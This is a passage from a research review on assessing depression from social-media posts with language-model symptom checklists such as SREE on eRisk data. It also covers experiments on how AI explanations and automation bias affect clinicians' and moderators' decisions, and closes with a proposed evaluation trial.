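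A simpler safeguard would be to send any post marked for thoughts of death to a person for review, whatever its symptom count. This would catch the first invented post. It would have made little difference on DepSeverity, because only 3 of the 56 severe test posts mention self-harm.

### A stress dataset with depression labels

That figure is strikingly low for a collection of posts labelled as severe depression, probably because, as Chen found, none of the posts came from a depression forum. DepSeverity is the relabelled stress collection mentioned at the start of the report, and all its distinct posts appear word for word in the original, Dreaddit. Dreaddit drew on ten forums, on subjects such as anxiety, post-traumatic stress, relationships, domestic violence, homelessness and food banks. The forums on anxiety and post-traumatic stress supplied 34 of the 56 severe test posts.

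Chen's simple model predicted the severity labels from Dreaddit's background fields. Adding post length, a sentiment score and counts of certain kinds of words raised its kappa to 0.404, about the same as that of the large models' checklists with fixed thresholds.

Chen also labelled about 100 posts from each collection by hand, without seeing the existing labels. On DepSign, Chen's labels agreed with the annotators' about as well as free reasoning did on the same posts (0.416). On DepSeverity the agreement was 0.199, and 13 of the 25 posts labelled severe seemed to Chen to contain nothing depressive. Chen is not a clinician, and the original annotators' guidelines are unavailable, so the comparison can't show whose labels were right.

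The 49 missed posts may deserve less weight, because some may describe an eviction or a violent partner, and most boxes on a checklist of depressive symptoms should stay empty for such posts. DepSign is the better test because its posts come from mental-health forums, and the checklist missed most of the severe cases there too.

### Filling in the checklist from a posting history

Someone who mentions one symptom in a post may mention others over several months. The eRisk competitions supply data for testing this. Their BDI-II task began in 2019, according to *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025). The 2019 to 2021 collections cover 170 Reddit users, with an average of roughly 390 to 520 posts each. BDI-Sen adds symptom labels to 2,529 sentences from the 2019 collection.

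Earlier systems mostly looked for posts whose wording resembled a questionnaire item, so they retrieved many posts about people other than the author. For example, "You're not worthless, please keep going" closely resembles the item on worthlessness, but its author is comforting someone else. Manduru and Domeniconi designed SREE (Symptom Retrieval and Evidence-Grounded Inference) to avoid such mistakes. It works in four steps.

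In the first step, a language model checks each post for all 21 symptoms. For each symptom it finds, it copies the shortest passage in which the writer reports that symptom and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1. The prompt rules out advice, quotations, hypothetical remarks and other people's symptoms. SREE discards any passage that isn't in the post or has a confidence below 0.70.

The second step removes repetition. Suppose that three passages from one user support the item on fatigue: "exhausted again", "so tired today" and "had to sit down halfway up the stairs". SREE gives each a relevance score, based on how closely it resembles the questionnaire item and its possible answers. It then looks for a small selection that represents all the passages well:

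value of a selection = the sum, over all passages, of the highest (relevance of a selected passage × its similarity to this passage)

Suppose "exhausted again", "so tired today" and the passage about the stairs have relevance scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. SREE picks "exhausted again" first, with a value of 0.80 + 0.72 + 0.16 = 1.68. Adding "so tired today" gains nothing, because it would represent itself at 0.70 and "exhausted again" already represents it at 0.72. Adding the stairs passage raises the last term from 0.16 to 0.60, a gain of 0.44. SREE stops when the next gain is less than 20 per cent of the first. Since 0.44 is 26 per cent of 1.68, it keeps the stairs passage and drops "so tired today".

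On average, this reduces seven or eight passages per symptom to fewer than two. The reduction matters because the language model that scores the symptoms gives repeated symptoms higher severity scores. When Manduru and Domeniconi gave it every passage, its scores rose with the number of passages (a correlation of about 0.5), but the users' own answers barely did (0.02 to 0.03). Selecting passages raised exact agreement with those answers by 1.9 to 7.2 percentage points. It may still lose useful information, since three complaints over three months indicate a longer problem than three in one evening.

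The third step checks whether the selected passages describe the writer. In the error mentioned earlier, the model had reported agitation in a user who worked at a mental-health clinic and had described children there becoming violent. It had also counted a modest remark in a discussion of tax as a sign of worthlessness, and a general comment about sin as a feeling of being punished. In this step, the model rereads the passages with the full posts and outputs "present", "uncertain" or "absent".

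In the fourth step, the model scores the symptom from 0 to 3 if the answer was "present" or "uncertain". If the answer was "absent", the score is 0. If the first step found no passage, SREE leaves the item blank.

The rule for "absent" is hard to reconcile with that last decision. The clinic worker's post about violent children doesn't show whether the worker is agitated. If that post is the only evidence, the item should be left blank, as it is for a user who never mentioned agitation.

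### Results on Reddit histories

Manduru and Domeniconi tested the first step on the 2019 users, counting a post as correct if it contained a sentence that BDI-Sen's annotators had marked as showing a symptom. SREE's precision was 0.17, compared with 0.09 or 0.10 for three earlier methods. It kept 86 posts per user, while the others kept between 123 and 147, and it found about as many correct posts.

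At a precision of 0.17, about five in six of the posts the model kept still had no labelled symptom. Some of these posts may contain unlabelled symptoms, because the annotators read only sentences that a search had selected. Raising the model's confidence threshold increases precision to 0.30 but also removes two-thirds of the posts that have a labelled symptom.

Manduru and Domeniconi scored the questionnaire only on items for which SREE had found evidence. SREE matched the users' answers exactly on 36 per cent of these items in the 2019 collection, 34 per cent in 2020 and 36 per cent in 2021. The best earlier methods, using the same language model and items, reached 33, 34 and 34 per cent. SREE came second or third on closeness to the right answer, which gives credit for near misses.

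These are small gains on a low base. Even with quoted evidence, the model gives the wrong score nearly two times out of three. A sentence about crying on the bus doesn't show whether the writer would choose "I cry more than I used to" or the next answer up.

### Silence about a symptom

SREE found no evidence for about 36 per cent of the items in the 2020 and 2021 collections. Scoring those items as zero would treat the users as if they had reported not having these problems.

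Filling blanks with zeros can change a user's severity band. Suppose a user's true total is 32, which eRisk counts as severe. SREE finds evidence for 14 items and scores them correctly, for a total of 22. The seven items the user never posted about account for the other 10 points. If the program scores those items as zero, the total stays at 22 and the user is classed as moderate.

When Manduru and Domeniconi filled the blanks with zeros, SREE put 20 per cent of the 2021 users in the right severity band, compared with 56 per cent for the best earlier method. The 2021 users had the highest average scores of the three groups, so the zeros reduced accuracy most there. The earlier methods probably benefited from being less strict. They nearly always retrieve some post, however loosely related, and a guess based on it is often closer to a severely depressed user's answer than zero is.

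In *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, Xu and colleagues make such guesses deliberately. Their system summarises a user's habits and writing style, then uses the summary to interpret indirect evidence. Someone who keeps cancelling plans might get a score for loss of interest even if they never mention losing interest. The best version put 52 per cent of the 2021 users in the right band, but it used different band limits from SREE, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Xu and colleagues warn that the system may still underestimate severe cases. A clinician would also find its reasoning harder to check, because no sentence in the posts reports the symptom.

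A good checklist should distinguish between symptoms a person shows, symptoms they deny and symptoms they don't mention. The extraction prompt in *EDA* (2026), a system for assessing depression from interviews, requires separate lists of quotations that support a symptom and quotations that deny one, and instructs the model not to fill in unsupported items. It also includes a field for other explanations in the person's own words, such as illness or medication. If the student with the neglected guitar had mentioned a sore wrist, a clinician would see it in such a checklist.

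In posts, the list of denied symptoms would usually be empty. People seldom write that their appetite is normal. Chen's models marked symptoms as absent in at most 0.54 per cent of their judgements, and prompting them to quote evidence for "absent" barely changed this. Denials are also harder to establish than symptoms, as Xu and colleagues explain in *EviDial*, their study of interviews. A sentence about waking at five can show disturbed sleep, but "I get to sleep all right" doesn't rule it out, because the person may still wake at five.

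People may be writing about a symptom even when a search for it returns few results. *On the incidence of depression symptoms on social media* (Ríssola, Aragón and colleagues, 2025) turned each BDI-II item into a search query and ran it on posts by people who said they had been diagnosed with depression. Indecisiveness and sleep produced strong matches, and sadness produced weak ones. Depressed people surely write about being sad, but they rarely use the questionnaire's words for it. On Reddit, the searches matched posts by people without a diagnosis about as well, so the amount someone writes about a topic such as sleep is a poor sign of depression.

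*Automatic Depressive Symptom Detection on Social Media Using the BDI-II* (2026) reports that detectors find emotional symptoms more reliably, and that behavioural and sensitive symptoms are under-represented in posts. A checklist based on social media will therefore tend to have more items filled in for someone whose depression shows as sadness than for someone who has stopped eating or lost interest in sex.

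### What a reader can check

A clinician with a checklist can quickly confirm that a quotation is genuine and see whether it concerns the writer. The second check is useful because language models are unreliable at it. In *EviDial*, Xu and colleagues altered transcripts in known ways, such as attributing a symptom to another person. Human annotators correctly identified the state of the evidence after these changes 80 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 28 per cent for individual language models, though technical errors caused some of the models' early failures.

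Checking takes longer if the model marks too much. Bao and colleagues gave a small model labelled examples of each BDI-II symptom and tested it on sentences from BDI-Sen. It found 101 of the 122 symptoms that annotators had marked, but it also marked 1,708 that they hadn't, or about 17 wrong marks for every right one. Replacing the examples with short guidelines for each symptom more than doubled the overall F1 to 0.39, which is still modest.

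Omissions are much harder to catch. If the model overlooks a sentence about not eating, the checklist records appetite as unclear, just as it would if the person had never mentioned food. SREE missed 144 of the 441 posts in the 2019 collection that contained a labelled symptom. The 2025 eRisk competition, which asked teams to rank sentences by their relevance to each symptom, had a similar result. About 88 per cent of the best system's top ten sentences were relevant, but a list as long as the number of known relevant sentences contained only 43 per cent of them.

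A clinician can check a single post for missed symptoms by reading it. Half of Chen's test posts had about 100 words or fewer, which takes less than a minute to read. The average history in the 2019 eRisk collection has about 24,000 words, too many for a clinician to read just to check a page of quotations. A clinic could instead have someone read a random sample of the posts from which the model quoted nothing. The share of those posts that contained a symptom would give the clinic a rough estimate of how much its checklists leave out.

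The checklist is most useful to someone who is about to talk to the person and can ask about symptoms the posts don't mention. A service that uses the number of symptoms found to decide who gets that conversation could give low priority to someone who mentions few symptoms but has found a new home for their cat, which can be a warning sign of suicide.

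## Clinicians who read the explanations

An explanation improves a reader's decisions if it helps them confirm more of the correct flags or overrule more of the wrong ones. Most studies of explanations for mental-health labels have measured easier things, such as whether the explanation resembles an expert's or whether experts find it relevant. The experiments on decisions come from related tasks, such as prescribing drugs and moderating hate speech, and they give little reason to assume that an explanation keeps readers from accepting a wrong label.

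### Resemblance and relevance

In *Explaining Models of Mental Health via Clinically Grounded Auxiliary Tasks*, Zirikly and Dredze (2022) tried to make explanations more useful to clinicians by drawing on the PHQ-9. They trained three models to label tweets as depressive and used LIME to find the ten words that contributed most to each label. They then pooled these words with the words that contributed to predictions of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and again kept the top ten.

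To score the results, an annotator with experience in mental-health research marked the phrases that indicated depression in 105 depressive tweets, and another expert checked 25 of them. Adding the symptom words raised recall from 0.61 to 0.629 for a linear model, from 0.267 to 0.276 for a small neural network, and from 0.524 to 0.533 for a network trained on depression and the symptoms together. If each tweet counted once, as the figures suggest, each gain is only one or two tweets out of 105.

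No clinician rated these explanations or used them to make a decision, and Zirikly and Dredze leave testing in a real clinic to later work. They acknowledge that for two of the three models, the added words can't explain the depression label, because separate models predicted the symptoms. Those words might still help a clinician find a useful phrase.

Two psychologists and a speech therapist each assessed the evidence spans that Bao and colleagues had extracted from Reddit posts as explanations. They reviewed the explanations for 209 posts and accepted 73, 53 and 77 per cent of them as relevant to a depressive symptom. All three accepted 86 and all three rejected 25, so they disagreed about nearly half. On average, any two experts agreed 69 per cent of the time, but chance alone would produce about 55 per cent agreement, so kappa was roughly 0.3.

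Bao and colleagues describe the accepted explanations as clinically useful, but they asked the experts only whether the explanations were relevant. The experts reviewed 209 explanations, exactly the number of posts that the model had flagged correctly, so they seem to have seen no explanations of wrong flags, the kind of explanation most likely to mislead a clinician.

Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang, in *PIFU*, describe a plan for 12 psychologists and psychiatrists to rate 200 explanations that language models wrote for posts about depression and anxiety. The clinicians would score each one from 1 to 5 for consistency with the post, reliability of the evidence and professionalism, and add a comment of up to 100 words. The paper contains no ratings, only the method and the formulas for combining them:

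plausibility = (sum of reliability ratings + sum of professionalism ratings) ÷ (number of explanations × sum of reliability × professionalism)

The original formula has an unusual symbol in place of the first plus sign. If the symbol means ordinary addition, two explanations with top marks get (10 + 10) ÷ (2 × 50) = 0.2, while two with the lowest marks get (2 + 2) ÷ (2 × 2) = 1, so the worst explanations would count as the most plausible. The proposed utility score rises when an explanation resembles the clinician's comment, even if the comment contradicts it. For example, the comment "Nothing here suggests insomnia" could raise the score of an explanation about insomnia.

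*What Symptoms and How Long?* presents a detector that shows symptoms and their duration, and reports a user study of how interpretable people found it. Like the other studies, this one did not follow patients, so it can't show whether explanations lead to better care.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested clinicians' decisions rather than their opinions. The clinicians chose treatments for depression and did not read posts, but the experiment compared the effects of right and wrong advice on the same clinicians.

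The participants were 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each made 17 antidepressant choices for invented patients, five without advice and 12 with advice that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a machine-learning model. Eight of the 12 recommendations named a drug that a panel of five experts considered among the best for that patient, and four named one the panel considered a poor choice.

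The advice came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. One kind was empty, stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Another listed four features of the patient's history, and the third gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Every clinician saw all four versions, with both right and wrong advice. A clinician's choice scored 1 if the panel rated the drug best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if worst.

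| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All kinds together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Wrong advice lowered their average to 0.299. Correct advice raised it to 0.384, but that increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. Over all 12 questions with advice, they averaged 0.356, no better than without it. They would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation.

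Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of features from the patient's history. They did clearly worse than they did unaided, but the difference from wrong advice with no explanation (0.262 against 0.298) could be chance. Listing features therefore failed to protect clinicians from bad advice in this experiment, but it is unclear whether it made the advice more harmful.

The clinicians' own impressions would not have revealed the problem. Their confidence was almost the same without advice (3.67 out of 5), with correct advice (3.65) and with wrong advice (3.62). They rated wrong advice slightly less helpful than correct advice (3.40 against 3.52). Among the wrong recommendations, those with a list of features had the worst results and the highest helpfulness rating, though the ratings were too close to distinguish reliably.

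The low scores also suggest that many clinicians disagreed with the panel. The patients were invented, so nobody can know whether a drug the panel considered wrong would have worked.

### Highlighted sentences and moderators' queues

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines sentences in a child's records that match DSM-5 criteria for autism, then counts the criteria to suggest a decision. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation.

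The clinicians made the right decision 57 per cent of the time with the tool and 67 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the tool's suggestion was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. When the suggestion was correct, trainees did slightly better than fully trained clinicians, getting 11 of 16 decisions right compared with 9 of 16. Confidence averaged 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2 after wrong suggestions and 1.31 after correct ones.

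The researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in one child's record stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not, and only two of the six people who used it on that case answered correctly, compared with three of the six who worked without it. Ten decisions about two children are far too few to estimate how often such a tool misleads people, but they show that a reader can have the evidence on the screen and still answer incorrectly.

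Experienced moderators may be harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts without an explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words tagged, for example as "target" or "dehumanising comparison". A tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth came with a wrong explanation.

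The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 per cent, and 84 per cent of the moderators preferred them. The general policy rule saved no time. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy noticeably, even on the harmless posts or those with wrong explanations. However, these moderators knew their policy well and could usually tell from the post alone whether it broke the policy. A moderator deciding whether someone is depressed has to infer something the post may not contain.

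No published experiment seems to have tested how explanations affect mental-health clinicians' decisions about flagged posts, though researchers have begun testing other AI tools with counsellors. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) reports a four-week trial of a tool for online counselling in which trained students played the clients. The trial measured whether counsellors accepted the tool, not whether the counselling improved, and found that errors in the generated text quickly undermined their trust. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns psychologists about over-reliance on AI, but its main demonstration comes from physicians.

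### How a genuine quotation can mislead

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It leads people to act on wrong advice from software and to miss problems that the software didn't flag.

Finding a quoted phrase in a post can make a check feel complete. In the earlier post about exam season, a moderator might stop at "Haven't slept since Sunday". To reject the label, the moderator has to read on to the trip to the coast and judge the whole post independently.

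People tend to skip this extra work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes earlier research that attributes automation bias to how people divide their attention and finds that they skip independent checks most when they have a lot to think about. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the safety report, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made people judging pathology images rely more on AI advice, while those with more professional experience relied on it less. Facebook's reviewers face similar time pressure, with a few minutes for each post.

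*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that an explanation can help if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out alone. Explanations are therefore probably more helpful for short posts, since searching years of posts for contrary evidence takes about as long as assessing the person from scratch.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid volunteers judged matters they had no stake in.

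Expertise doesn't always protect people from wrong advice, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms had been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

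Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the software might have given it anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for doctors who never saw the AI's output. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the matching errors would have happened without the AI.

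### Judging first and hearing the other side

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that asking people for their own answer before they see the software's reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, however. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

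Showing the explanation later has had mixed results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate at one reasoning task, but adding an explanation afterwards raised their confidence without further improving their accuracy. But on law-school admission test questions, people with explanations were the best at overruling the AI's mistakes. Prompting people to reflect may also help. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

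Another remedy is to show the evidence against a label as well as the evidence for it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany who had to report illegal posts and choose the law each one broke. Some had no AI help, some saw one suggested law with a short rationale, and some saw arguments for and against several laws with none selected. Everyone with AI help got correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on another.

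When the AI was wrong, 74 per cent of those who saw both sides chose the right law, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw one suggestion. When it was right, 82 per cent of those who saw both sides chose correctly, compared with 87 per cent of those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could be chance. Those who saw one suggestion also took less time, a median of 204 seconds compared with 236. At face value, these figures mean that showing both sides gives better results overall if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven, and in the earlier screening example, about seven in ten of the detector's flags were wrong.

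The opposing arguments may not have caused the benefit, because the people who saw them also saw no suggested answer, and removing the suggestion might have been enough. The benefit was greatest when the wrong law closely resembled the right one, which is encouraging for detecting depression, since ordinary exhaustion or grief can look very similar. But people who saw both sides wrote no better reasons for their reports than anyone else.

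Explanations can also draw readers' attention to what they are likely to overlook. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with AI systems were toxic. In every condition, they saw the verdict of one group of earlier raters. They were right 61 per cent of the time when they also saw short notes on the signs that this group tended to miss, compared with 50 per cent without notes and 48 per cent when they saw another model's prediction instead. For the exam-season post, such a note might read "expects to feel better on Friday".

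Software can also withhold an answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports that this approach reduces the harm from automation bias overall but leads to more missed cases. Missed cases are a serious problem in suicide screening, where a reviewer may be reassured by the absence of a flag.

### A trial with posts

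A trial could measure how explanations affect people who review posts. Researchers would recruit adults who agree to share their recent posts and to take a structured interview based on DSM-5 within a few days of their last post. The interviewers would not see the posts or the detector's output. The researchers would then run a finished detector on the posts and select a mixture of correct flags, wrong flags, depressed people the detector missed and healthy people it did not flag.

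Researchers could test the explanations by randomly assigning moderators and clinicians to three groups. The first would read only the posts, the second would also see the detector's label, and the third would see the posts, the label and its explanation. All three groups would judge whether the same people are currently depressed. The first group must not know which posts the detector flagged, so they couldn't work from a moderator's ordinary queue, which contains only posts that someone or something has flagged.

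Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the label, and comparing the last two would show what the explanation added. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switch to after first disagreeing. In this trial, the group that reads only the posts would show how many reviewers make the same mistakes without the AI.

The researchers should report correct and wrong flags separately. Suppose that the detector flags 100 people, of whom 30 are depressed, and that the results are as follows (the figures are invented):

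| What reviewers see | Depressed people they identify, out of 30 | Healthy people they wrongly call depressed, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 18 | 21 |
| Post and label | 24 | 28 |
| Post, label and explanation | 27 | 35 |

Here, clinicians who read the explanation identify three more depressed people but also raise seven more false alarms. A counselling service that sends a friendly message might accept this trade-off, but a platform that may call the police should not. A study that used only correct flags would have reported the three additional detections without revealing the false alarms.

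The trial would need far more decisions on wrong flags than the ten that Leroy and colleagues had in total. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the share of wrong flags that reviewers accept, each group would have to make about 385 independent decisions. Decisions by the same reviewer are not independent. If each reviewer judged 20 wrong flags and their decisions had a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 750 decisions, or 38 reviewers. Using the same posts for many reviewers would increase the number further.

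Wrong flags should also be as common in a trial as they are in practice, because people adjust their trust to the errors they notice. If seven flags in ten are false, reviewers may learn to dismiss them, including the correct ones. A trial in which the detector is usually right would not show this.

With more participants, researchers could add a group that sees evidence for and against the label, and in each group that sees a label, they could ask half the participants to judge the post before the label is shown. They could also include correct flags with bad explanations, such as one that quotes the sister's crying as the student's own. Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell from this post".

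Anyone whose interview revealed a risk of suicide would need help that day, so the reviewers would have to assess the posts afterwards, and their judgements would not affect anyone's care. Researchers would have to run a further trial in a working service, and follow the people it flagged, to find out whether better judgements lead to better care.
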